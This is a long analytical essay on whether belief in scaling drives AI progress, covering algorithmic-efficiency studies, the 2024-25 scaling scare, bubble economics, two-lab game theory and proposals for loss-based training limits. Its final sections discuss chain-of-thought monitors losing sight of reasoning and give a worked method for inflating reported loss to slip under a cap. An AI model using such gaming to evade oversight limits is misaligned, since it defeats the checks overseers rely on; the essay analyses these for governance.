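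*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) looked for such effects in real inventions. Earlier research had estimated that better methods made language model training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team removed modern features from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most features saved less than half the compute, and their benefit was about the same at every scale tested. Together, the tested improvements, including the transformer itself, made a small model only about 8 times as efficient.

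The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time, increased as models grew. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, but 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The team extrapolated that, at compute budgets typical of 2023, switching to transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. Changing from Kaplan's ratio of parameters to text to Chinchilla's reduced it by a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 percent of the gains the team could explain.

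Hestness and colleagues found earlier that better designs lower the curve without making it steeper. That was true of most inventions Gundlach and colleagues tested, but the transformer seems to be an important exception. Belief can therefore affect which curve a lab is on, because it influences which designs researchers explore and improve.

The factor of 352 is uncertain because the largest transformer in the experiment had 29 million parameters, about 1/6,000 as many as GPT-3, and small errors in the LSTM's slope would change the estimate considerably. The comparison may also favor transformers, which researchers have spent years learning how to scale. Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how best to scale LSTMs, and more of it might have narrowed the gap.

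There is good evidence that scale made certain methods more valuable, but much weaker evidence that people invented them because they expected to scale. The original transformer was a translation system. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that training it took 0.089 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day), about 1/20,000 of the compute used to train AlphaGo Zero. Google found the design without a giant training run and then, by Brin's account, didn't take it very seriously. The Chinchilla ratio corrected a mistake that the first scaling law had encouraged.

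### Hooker and Sutton on what the field neglects

Attention to methods that benefit from scale leaves less for other methods. The computer scientist Sara Hooker has questioned whether bigger is always better, including in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker's later paper, *On the slow death of scaling*, argues that the explosion in compute "marginalized academia" while companies stopped publishing their methods. Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* says Hooker supports the case against size with examples of small models that beat much larger ones. For example, Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with less than a twentieth of its parameters.

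Comparisons between newer small models and older, larger ones show that size alone doesn't determine performance, but they don't show that more compute has stopped helping. Llama 3 8B, for instance, took more compute to train than the much larger Chinchilla. Newer small models also benefit from better data and methods, which a lab could use in a larger model too.

Hooker's argument about neglect is harder to answer. Gwern lists areas of research that faded as general models improved, including text style transfer and much of the automated search for better network designs. Gwern also writes that DeepMind stopped working on Gato, a single model that could chat, play games and control a robot arm, when Google concentrated on competing with ChatGPT. Some of these lines of research probably deserved to end, but researchers can't tell how good an abandoned method would have become.

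Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is the standard reply to the view that belief drives the trend. Sutton reviews decades of AI research and argues that general methods that use more computation, mainly search and learning, have repeatedly beaten methods built on human expertise. Chess programs that searched enormous numbers of moves beat programs that relied on rules from expert players. Something similar happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers had often spent years on the losing methods, so lack of effort doesn't easily explain why those methods lost.

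Sutton's lesson is about which methods to choose, and it depends on computation becoming steadily cheaper. It doesn't imply that a company should raise its compute budget 3.5-fold every year. It also covers only methods that people had tried, so it is compatible with Hooker's point and doesn't rule out that a neglected general method would use compute better than transformers do.

Both arguments bear on whether labs with little compute can find better methods. After GPT-3 came out, the researcher Denny Britz told VentureBeat that limited resources might help small labs by making them think harder about why methods work. But Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method might look worse than its rivals in small experiments and better in large ones. A university could discover such a method and discard it because it lacked the compute to test it properly. Gwern similarly observes that older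 papers on training one model with several kinds of data had the right idea but not enough compute to prove it.

### When one input slows

Epoch AI estimates that the amount of AI computing capacity added worldwide grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Over the same period, test scores improved faster. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved for much of that time, while its models kept improving through later stages of training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching from ordinary to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though the answers cost more to produce.

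Whether this confirms the belief in scaling depends on what people believed. Anyone who predicted in 2023 that larger pretraining runs would steadily improve OpenAI's models was wrong about the next two years. The broader prediction that labs would find some way to keep improving models with more compute came true. The still broader prediction that AI would keep getting better also came true, but it would have come true even if all the progress had come from better methods on the same chips.

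The second prediction matters most to a company that buys chips, because the same chips can often serve either kind of training. It can also fail, if labs keep adding compute at every stage and their models stop improving. Investors who paid for chips because they expected larger pretraining runs helped finance the experiments that made other uses of compute successful, so their belief partly fulfilled a broader forecast than the one they held. But people who count every such change as a success for "scaling" are adjusting the forecast after the fact, as people did with the different versions of Moore's law.

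Gains from better methods may also depend on growth in compute more than they seem to. In one of Gundlach and colleagues' examples, labs add mixture-of-experts designs to transformers and keep training them with more compute. Efficiency appears to improve by 63 percent a year when the baseline is LSTMs, but the gain over ordinary transformers is a constant factor of two, with no yearly improvement. The apparent progress comes from using an existing invention at ever larger scales, and it would stop if compute stopped growing.

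Davidson thinks this effect is small in AI companies' figures, because they probably compare new methods with those from a few months or a year earlier. Suppose a lab trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. If the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the second model, the new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of scale, the lab could train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ operations. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that model, the new methods are 2.5 times as efficient at the original scale. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the real numbers.

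### Labs with fewer chips

Chinese labs offer a partial comparison because US export controls restrict their access to the most advanced AI chips. DeepSeek uses scaling laws to plan its models, so it shares the belief in scaling but has a harder time acting on it. If such labs kept falling further behind, the capability trend would seem to depend heavily on access to compute.

So far, the gap between open and closed models looks modest in at least cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model on its index of cybersecurity skills. It matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that delay equals about a 2.4-fold difference in compute. A lab with a larger compute disadvantage must have made up the difference with better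 methods or by learning from the leaders.

The second possibility limits the comparison. A follower can read the leaders' papers, train on text their models produce, and skip experiments it knows have failed. It also knows that a given level of performance is possible. Chinese models are therefore evidence of how cheaply a lab can follow, but not of how far the leaders would have got with the same chips. To measure the effect of belief, we would want a lab with plenty of chips and little faith in scaling. Google in the years after 2017 is closer to that than DeepSeek is.

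### A separate answer for each claim

The scaling relation is a technical fact. Measurements in several fields support it, and at least three theories explain how it could arise regardless of what people expect. But belief has influenced which networks and datasets researchers measured, and the choice of network can affect the slope of the scaling curve. If someone tuned the LSTM or a neglected design as thoroughly as the transformer and found an equally steep curve, the case for transformers would look more like a result of the attention researchers have given them.

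Belief in scaling has probably sped up the compute trend by several years, at least since OpenAI reorganized itself to pay for scale. Labs would probably have scaled eventually without that belief, because each larger model gave them new evidence and Google already had the chips. Google's internal plans from 2018 to 2020 could change this judgment. Belief explains more of OpenAI's lead if Google's managers rejected larger runs because they expected little improvement, and less if they trusted the scaling results but held back to protect the company's reputation.

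Belief and technical opportunity have both contributed a great deal to the capability trend. Confident investors paid for the search, but researchers still had to find methods that worked, and the methods that drove progress in 2024 and 2025 were not the ones the original scaling laws described. This is the least certain of the three judgments, because nobody outside the labs knows how much of the recent progress required more compute. Davidson's test would help answer that question. If new methods keep most of their advantage when a lab trains them with last year's compute, models could improve for some time after spending levels off. If most of the advantage disappears, the capability trend depends on the compute trend, which depends on people continuing to believe in it.

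## What happens to the shared plan if returns weaken

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT models were improving more slowly and that the company was looking for new techniques to make up for it. Google was changing its approach for similar reasons. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and it didn't consistently beat GPT-4 at programming.

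### The scare of 2024 and 2025

Reuters published a similar report the same month. *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024) cited three people who knew of delays and disappointing results at major labs trying to surpass GPT-4. Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He had earlier supported scaling, urging OpenAI in 2017 to increase its hardware spending exponentially. But he had since founded a competing lab, Safe Superintelligence, which was working on an alternative, so he had a reason to stress the limits of the old method.

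He went further in December, telling the NeurIPS research conference that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end." According to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*, his reason is that compute keeps growing but data doesn't, because there is only one internet.

According to the corrected Chinchilla formula, a lab with a model of 700 billion parameters trained on 14 trillion tokens of text could lower the loss by 0.038 if it had 100 times the compute and ten times as much text. If it found no new text and used all the extra compute for more parameters, it could still lower the loss by 0.029. After that, adding parameters could lower it by at most another 0.007. A shortage of text would therefore reduce the gains only modestly at first, then nearly end them unless the lab could reuse its text or generate more.

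The next shock came on January 27, 2025, when Nvidia's shares fell by 16.86 percent after the success of a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, more than any other company had ever lost in a day, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that shares elsewhere in the supply chain also fell, by over 19 percent at Broadcom, more than 15 percent at the chip manufacturer TSMC and nearly 8 percent at ASML, which makes machines for TSMC.

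Orion had raised doubts about technical returns because a lab had apparently spent more and gained little. DeepSeek worried investors for a different reason. It seemed to have gained a great deal for very little money, which was good news about technical returns. But if a follower could cheaply match an expensive model, the lab that built it might never earn its money back.

In February 2025, OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5. On April 14, it told developers that it would remove the model from its API on July 14. OpenAI said the newer GPT-4.1 performed similarly or better in many important areas "at much lower cost and latency", according to ITdaily's *OpenAI wants to remove largest AI model GPT-4.5 from API*. In August, Altman wrote in a post that Willison (2025) reproduces that only subscribers to the expensive Pro plan could still choose GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT because "it costs a lot of GPUs".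 OpenAI scheduled the model's final removal from ChatGPT for June 27, 2026.

Some customers were sorry to lose GPT-4.5. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum about the withdrawal, one developer wrote that GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o in their own tests but was still far behind GPT-4.5. The larger pretraining run had improved the model, but not enough to justify the cost of running it.

### New methods, larger budgets

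OpenAI already had another use for its compute. It had released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, two months before the bad news about Orion. According to The Decoder, Altman said in early November that the company would focus on o1 and its successors. Hu and Tong found that researchers at Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind were working on their own versions. Noam Brown, who worked on o1, said that in poker, letting a program think for 20 seconds helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it for 100,000 times longer. Few tasks are likely to benefit this much from extra thinking time, but the example shows why labs thought they had been neglecting a more efficient way to use compute.

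In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but scored 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, to GPT-4o's 127. GPT-4.5, which had a much larger pretraining run, scored 137. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning therefore raised the score about twice as much as scaling up pretraining did.

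The earlier slowdown may have been partly a choice. Epoch AI scores GPT-4, from March 2023, at 126.2 and Claude 3 Opus, the best model of its kind eleven months later, at 126.5. SemiAnalysis attributes the lack of progress in this period mostly to priorities, since OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4, not smarter. A lab that uses its improvements to cut costs will appear to make little progress on a chart of the best scores.

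Spending rose throughout, and the four largest cloud companies planned to spend up to 80 percent more in 2026 than in 2025. Nvidia recovered and accounted for more than 15 percent of all U.S. stock market gains in 2025, according to the latest findings of Stanford's AI100 study, which Ana Maria Constantin (2026) summarizes in *Stanford AI100 report*.

The shared plan survived mainly because most of the hardware could serve the new methods. A data center that a lab had ordered for a large pretraining run could instead generate millions of practice answers for reinforcement learning, or run reasoning models for customers. A lab would have had reason to cancel an order only if it expected no use for the chips at all. Suppliers could also offer a new forecast of demand. In October 2024, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was already calling longer reasoning "a second scaling law" and said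 it added to demand for the company's latest chips. When DeepSeek's model appeared, Nvidia praised it as a perfect example of the same kind of scaling.

Timing also helped, because the labs changed direction within a few months of one another and each could see that its rivals were still building. If reasoning models had arrived two years later, labs would have had to justify their orders with GPT-4.5, a model that OpenAI found too expensive to keep offering. The episode shows that confidence can survive the failure of one method when another is ready, but it is little evidence of what would happen if no other method were ready.

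Pretraining regained prominence in 2026. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called recent progress "surprisingly slow" and promised large improvements, according to The Decoder (*OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*). The Decoder suggests that GPT-5.5 could be the base for a new generation of reasoning models, as GPT-4o was for o1 and o3.

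This only works if the base model is cheap enough to run. During reinforcement learning the model produces its own practice answers, so if each token costs ten times as much, the lab gets a tenth as many answers for the same money. This may be why GPT-4.5 never played the same role as GPT-5.5, although its loss was about as low. As newer hardware makes large models cheaper to run, a pretraining gain that was once too expensive to use can become profitable.

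### Two ways for returns to decline

If the decline lasts, we need to separate technical returns from economic ones, because either can fall without the other. For example, a leading model might earn its developer 2 a month, after running costs, until followers match it. If they need seven months, the model is worth 14, which was the value of a training run in the two-lab game. If they learn to match it in four and a half months, the same model is worth only 9, even though its loss and test scores haven't changed.

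A lab might get only half the usual improvement from its next training run, yet it could earn more from that run than from the previous one if the improvement makes the model just reliable enough to do a job that companies pay people for.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, show how much depends on what customers want. They assume that an answer of T tokens is right only if every token is right, and that errors are independent. If L is the part of the loss above the floor, the chance of a mistake is

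$$\epsilon = 1 - e^{-LT} \approx LT$$

when mistakes are rare. To halve the error rate, a lab has to halve L, which takes about 90 times the training compute with DeepMind's original constants (and about 49 times with the corrected ones).

Fogelson and colleagues then compare two software engineers. One checks an AI agent's work every few hours and wants each piece to be right. The other wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible. Suppose the agent makes a mistake in 1 percent of its steps, and a lab cuts that to 0.5 percent. The first engineer sees the per-step success rate rise from 99 to 99.5 percent and may not care. For the second, the number of steps the agent can complete with a 50 percent chance of success rises from 69 to 138.

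The leading labs will lose their reason to keep scaling if most customers resemble the first engineer and eventually settle for a cheap model that is slightly behind. If most resemble the second, they will keep paying for the best model, but pretraining alone will still improve it slowly. With compute growing fivefold a year, a 90-fold increase takes almost three years, while METR's time horizons have recently doubled about every four months. If this simple model of errors is roughly right, most of the recent growth in time horizons must have come from reinforcement learning, better data and other changes in method.

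### The two-lab game with a less valuable run

In the two-lab game, a run costs each lab 10 if both commit and 16 if only one does. A lab will commit only if it is confident enough that its rival will too, and the table shows how confident it must be. The last column adds the penalty of 3 for staying out while the rival goes ahead.

| Value of the run | Confidence needed without the penalty | Confidence needed with the penalty |
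|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| 11 | 5/6 | 5/9 |
| 9 | never commits | 7/9 |
| 6 | never commits | never commits |

When the run's value falls by about a fifth, from 14 to 11, the confidence a lab needs without the penalty rises from 33 to 83 percent. The investment is still good for both labs if both make it, but much less doubt is now enough to stop them.

If the value falls to 9, neither lab would invest without rivalry. With the rivalry penalty, both may keep investing at a loss of 1 each, as in the race described earlier. An outsider would see two companies building data centers as confidently as before and could easily conclude that returns were still good. Rivalry can sustain this spending until the value falls below 7.

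### Learning the limit by passing it

In the game, both labs know what a run is worth. In *Informational overshooting, booms, and crashes*, Zeira (1997) studied what happens when nobody knows how long growth will last. A company's dividends rise at a steady rate until an unknown date, then stay level. Each day that dividends keep rising, rational investors rule out another possible stopping date, so they move their estimates later and the share price climbs. When growth stops, they learn the date at once.

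Let p be the share price while growth continues, and P the price that would be right if growth stopped today. Zeira shows that

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = (r + \lambda)(p - P)$$

where r is the interest rate and λ is the chance per year that growth is about to stop, given that it hasn't yet. The price stays above P throughout the boom because investors are also paying for growth that may still come.

If λ is constant and dividends grow at rate a, the solution is simple:

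$$p = \frac{r+\lambda}{r+\lambda-a}\,P$$

Share prices fall further when growth stops if investors expected it to last longer. With an interest rate of 5 percent, growth of 20 percent and a 25 percent chance each year that growth stops, shares trade at three times P. When growth stops, they fall to P, a loss of two thirds, although the company pays the same dividend as the day before. If the yearly chance of stopping were 50 percent, shares would trade at only 1.6 times P and lose 36 percent.

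Zeira's second model is closer to AI. Firms add capital that is fully productive up to some total amount and useless beyond it, and nobody knows the limit until the economy reaches it. Everyone invests as fast as possible, profits and share prices rise together, and prices crash when capital reaches the limit. The model shows that a crash doesn't require anyone to have been foolish, though Zeira doesn't deny that mass psychology makes booms and crashes worse. He observes that after the crashes he studied, including those of 1929 and 1987, prices were still higher than before the boom, which suggests that part of each boom reflected real growth.

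AI labs face several limits of this kind. Nobody knows how far pretraining loss can fall on real text. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki lists this unknown floor among the difficulties of using loss to set limits on development. But loss approaches its floor gradually, so a lab can fit a curve to its small runs and see the gains shrinking. Zeira's sudden limit better describes economic returns, because a lab can't run a small experiment to learn how many companies will pay for a model that works alone for a month.

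Delivery times would make the overshoot larger than in Zeira's model, where firms stop investing as soon as they reach the limit. If the industry's compute doubles every year and orders take two years to arrive, labs that discovered the limit today would end up with four times as much compute as they could use profitably, unless they canceled some of their orders.

Investors can also mislead one another. *Herding Through Booms and Busts* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2023) models a new technology of unknown quality, which investors judge by their own information and by how much others are investing. If their first impressions are too optimistic, a boom and bust can follow even though everyone reasons correctly. A pension fund that can't see a lab's loss curves is in this position when it takes a rival lab's data center as evidence that scaling works.

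### Speculative growth

Overvaluation can also leave behind useful AI capital. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) describes an economy in which AI systems do work that people used to do. Income shifts to the owners of capital, who save more of it, and their savings lower the interest rate. The lower rate makes it worthwhile to keep a very large amount of AI capital. An economy that already has that much can sustain it, but one that starts with little won't reach that level if investors price everything correctly, because returns along the way are too low.

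Temporary optimism can carry it across. Investors see good news and imagine an extra return, x, which raises share prices and so investment. In the unfavorable case, where the extra return never appears, they gradually give up the belief:

$$x_t = \frac{x_0}{1+h\,t}$$

Here h measures how quickly they learn. Meanwhile, every data center they build reduces the amount of optimism the economy still needs. The boom succeeds if enough capital is in place before optimism falls below that amount.

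An imagined extra return of 6 percent shrinks to 2 percent after four years if h is 0.5, while one of 4 percent shrinks only to 2.9 percent if h is 0.1. Labs with modest but stable optimism can therefore finish a buildout that labs with stronger but less stable optimism would abandon.

Share prices fall whether the boom succeeds or fails. They decline smoothly if it succeeds, and the capital stays in use, but if it fails they drop suddenly and the economy returns to where it started. Caballero concludes that speculation can validate "a destination, not a price". Investors in a successful boom are right that AI will transform production but wrong about their own returns, and they bear most of the loss. In Merton's bank example, by contrast, the rumor came true exactly as people told it. In a January 2026 version, Caballero had described a possible "self-fulfilling crash" set off by a loss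 of confidence.

The model doesn't show whether the real economy has such a threshold, or how near it is. Caballero's numbers are only illustrations, and the depreciation rate matters a great deal here. Capital in the example wears out at 5 percent a year, so 77 percent of it remains after five years. If AI chips lose 20 percent of their value each year, only a third remains. Buildings and power connections last much longer, but a boom in chips will leave a lasting legacy only if the chips are steadily replaced, and someone must still be willing to pay for that after the optimism has gone.

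### Who would change course first

Shareholders can react within hours, as they did to DeepSeek, but a fall in share prices doesn't cancel orders. The fall matters mostly to companies that need to sell new shares, and labs depend on such sales more than Amazon or Google do.

Lenders would probably pull back next. They share little of the gain if AI succeeds and can lose their money if it doesn't, so they have less reason to wait for better news. A lender that has promised to release money in stages, as in the deal to buy TPUs for Anthropic, generally can't back out just because it has changed its mind about scaling, but it can refuse the next deal or ask for more collateral. *Russell's Teapot*, a working paper from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, counts private lenders' exposure to data centers among the signs that the AI bubble has reached its peak.

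Cloud companies have more freedom because they can order fewer chips while they finish the buildings, and they have other customers for some of the capacity. Their suppliers would lose sales soon afterward, and those that had just expanded their factories would suffer most.

Labs are likely to learn that returns are weakening before anyone else does, but to be the last to cut their commitments. Kaplan writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so a lab would notice if its scaling curve flattened. It could respond without telling outsiders or canceling anything. Anthropic, for example, spends about four times as much on compute and infrastructure for research and development as on serving customers, so it could shrink its next training run and use the freed machines to serve existing models to customers. Contract totals and chip deliveries would look normal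 even though the compute trend, measured by the growth of the largest training runs, had already slowed.

Because Anthropic can't cancel most of its long-term contracts, data centers would continue to open for years even if confidence in scaling disappeared tomorrow. Growth during those years would no longer be evidence that anyone believed in scaling.

A contract protects a supplier only as long as the customer can pay. Anthropic owes fixed minimum amounts, but its own customers can often leave with little notice. It could absorb a small revenue shortfall through lower profits and still pay in full, but a large one could leave it unable to pay. Suppliers would then have to choose between accepting less money and taking back machines that other labs might not want either. Contracts therefore keep suppliers' income steady when demand falls slightly, but can make that income drop more abruptly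 when demand falls a lot.

### Why secrecy favors a sudden break

In the two-lab game, suppose both labs have had a disappointing run, and each now thinks the next one is worth 11. Neither tells the other. Each sees its rival's building sites and estimates a 70 percent chance that the rival will commit. Given the penalty for falling behind, a 56 percent chance is enough to make committing worthwhile, so both commit. Then a newspaper reports that one of the runs went badly. Each lab lowers its estimate to 50 percent and both stop, although their technology has not changed.

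If the labs had published their losses throughout, each would have seen the other's gains shrinking and could have adjusted its plans gradually. With secrecy, doubts build up privately, then come out all at once when a public event shows that others share them. The penalty also contributes, because without it labs would need 83 percent confidence to commit, and both would have stopped after their disappointing runs.

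The scare of 2024 and 2025 only partly fits this account. News reached investors suddenly and Nvidia's share price fell sharply in a day, but labs kept building because they had private evidence from reasoning models that the next training run was worth more than outsiders feared. Secrecy can hide weakening returns, but it can also protect the plan from a false alarm.

Labs have also become somewhat less secretive since then. OpenAI and Anthropic have published loss curves, and Anthropic will have to report its revenue every quarter once its shares trade publicly. If growth slows, investors can then lower their expectations gradually. But revenue reflects economic returns, and a weak training run may take a year or more to affect it.

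### The signs in late 2026

The most worrying economic news is that OpenAI's revenue may have stalled. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, puts the company's annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Two months is a short time, and OpenAI may have lost customers to a competitor, which would be a problem for OpenAI but not necessarily for the industry's returns. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45 percent in the third quarter, a rate that would more than quadruple it in a year.

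There are also hints that better models attract less extra business than they used to. The investor Tomasz Tunguz studied OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Among the leading models, the share of usage going to those that scored within 10 percent of the best one available fell from about 17.5 percent in the thirteen weeks from November 2025 to 14.6 percent in the thirteen weeks to late May 2026. Such a trend would be bad for labs, which need customers to pay more for the newest model.

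The decline is small, however, and could also reflect a rapid rise in the best score, which can push a popular model out of the 10 percent band even if it keeps all its users. Developers who use a service like OpenRouter may also care more about price than large companies that buy directly from a lab do. The figures end in May, before most of the models with much lower pretraining loss came out.

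The AI100 panel, twelve experts under the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, is pessimistic about both the technical and economic returns. As Ana Maria Constantin reports, the panel thinks scaling is running short of new, high-quality data and that compute for the largest models costs too much. It expects smaller models, smarter algorithms and longer reasoning to matter more. It also concludes that "AI is not yet paying its way," having found no sign of AI's economic impact in national statistics or in companies' returns.

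The panel published its findings on November 10, 2026, twelve days before OpenAI released the loss curve that had been falling about seven times as fast since February. Raschka takes that curve as confirmation that pretraining has not plateaued. It doesn't show how much compute the gains required, so the panel could still be right about the expense. But the claim that data is running out now looks weaker, since OpenAI has evidently found some way around the shortage. Lorica adds that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027, with AI doing part of the work. Pachocki's position gives him an obvious interest in that forecast.

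The panel's economic judgment is harder to dismiss. Anthropic's revenue comes from companies that expect its models to save or earn them money. Those companies are increasing their spending for now, but they can cut it within weeks if they can't find the benefit in their accounts a year or two from now.

*Russell's Teapot* adds two warning signs, cash shortages at important AI companies and an emerging price war. OpenAI's losses are consistent with a cash shortage. A price war would lower the value of a training run even if models improved as fast as ever, because customers would keep most of the gain. Data center construction could also slow for reasons unrelated to returns. In November 2026, U.S. voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Constantin.

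Together, these signs give little reason to think that technical returns have entered a lasting decline. The economic evidence is mixed, with one leading lab apparently stalled and the other growing very fast. The most plausible danger is that models keep improving but competition, impatient customers or cheap followers keep labs from earning enough to meet their commitments.

### Telling a pause from a decline

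OpenAI's flat years turned out to be a pause at one company, though many people had thought they were the end of pretraining. The table lists what observers could expect to see in four situations.

| Situation | Loss from a larger run | Revenue | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause at one lab | Stalls there and falls elsewhere | Moves to rivals | The lab fixes its methods and catches up |
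| Lasting technical decline | Misses the forecast at several labs | Can still grow as customers find new uses | Labs shift compute to other training and to customers |
| Lasting economic decline | Follows the forecast | Flattens across the industry, even if usage rises | Labs and cloud companies sign fewer contracts |
| Decline in both | Misses the forecast at several labs | Falls behind commitments | Labs complete what they must pay for and stop |

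The most useful technical evidence would be loss plotted against training compute, from several labs. If three labs each complete a run with ten times the compute and all get losses well above what their fitted curves predicted, the underlying trend has probably weakened. Even then, reinforcement learning might sustain the capability trend, so observers would want to know whether a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute still raises scores as much as the last one did.

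Total revenue can be a misleading measure of economic returns because part of it circulates within the AI industry. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026) proposes testing whether the risk of a bubble rises when companies justify AI spending by demand from firms that depend on AI spending. Nobody has yet run the test in that form. If the hypothesis is right, a cloud company's sales to a lab that relies on investors' money would be weaker evidence of returns than a lab's sales to a hospital or a bank. If sales to such outside customers keep growing while prices fall, the industry is probably in a price war. If those sales flatten even as prices fall, customers have reached the limit of what they need.

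New contracts are a better guide to belief in scaling than total spending, which will reflect earlier commitments until at least 2030. The price of renting chips for a few months may be a better guide still. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was so short of compute that it bought $5 billion of it on short-term contracts. In a lasting decline, labs would have spare capacity, and short-term prices would fall well before the last long-term contracts expired.

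## Using the same curve to agree on a slowdown

Labs that use a loss curve to justify larger training runs could also use it to decide when to stop. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to coordinate on a slower pace of development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI's chief scientist made a similar appeal that month in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting a model to try to do the right thing by human standards) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce shared safety standards.

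The essay also shows why a lab might not slow down alone. OpenAI is steering its research toward AI that improves itself because it considers this "the only way to remain at the frontier", though Pachocki doesn't argue that greatly accelerating AI research is right for the field as a whole. He gives much the same reason for OpenAI's decision, around 2017, to seek far more compute than it had planned. This is the race from the two-lab game, in which both labs would be better off stopping together but neither wants to stop alone.

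### A limit set in loss

When Pachocki published OpenAI's loss curve in November, he also proposed that labs adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. No lab would cross a limit until researchers had made a specified advance in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central paragraph, where Pachocki says he expects "further transformative capabilities" once loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

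A loss of 0.70 may be close. OpenAI's first models to solve open mathematical problems had a loss of about 0.76. At the rate Cotra and colleagues measured after February 2026, loss would fall from there to 0.70 in under five months. At the earlier rate, it would take nearly three years.

Pachocki's example of a sufficient advance is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI depends on the current monitors to study how its models behave in new situations. But as better pretraining lowers loss, a model can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for the monitors to read. This is a good reason to tie the limit to loss.

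A limit on compute would miss much of the recent progress. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer. These included models that advanced the state of the art. A cap at 10²⁶, the threshold in California's SB 53, would have allowed most of that year's Claude models.

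But a cap on pretraining loss also assumes that the important progress happens in pretraining. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, criticized new AI laws for making that assumption just as companies were turning to reasoning models.

### Kaplan's three objections

Jared Kaplan replied on December 4, praising the proposal and agreeing that labs must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. He thought loss was an excellent research tool but had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

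First, loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's capability index, which gives these models ratings similar to those from Epoch's index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
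| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's models show the same problem. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, scores on Epoch's index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. The first rate is 52 percent of the second, with a range of 35 to 75 percent, so freezing loss would at most roughly halve the pace. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models, or to a world with a cap, where labs would put more effort into the later training stages. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that labs could turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers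 without lowering the loss further.

Kaplan's second objection, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), is that a lab could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model, for example by changing how it trains. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

A lab could also raise its reported loss with a less extreme change. Suppose a model with a loss of 0.65 gives 10 percent of its probability, at every step, to a meaningless token that never occurs in real text. Every correct token then gets nine tenths of its former probability, which adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, to the loss. The lab can report 0.755, above a limit of 0.70, and block the token when it uses the model. An auditor who inspected the probabilities would spot this immediately. Subtler methods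 are harder to judge, because a lab may have honest reasons to change its tokenizer or train for something other than predicting the next token.

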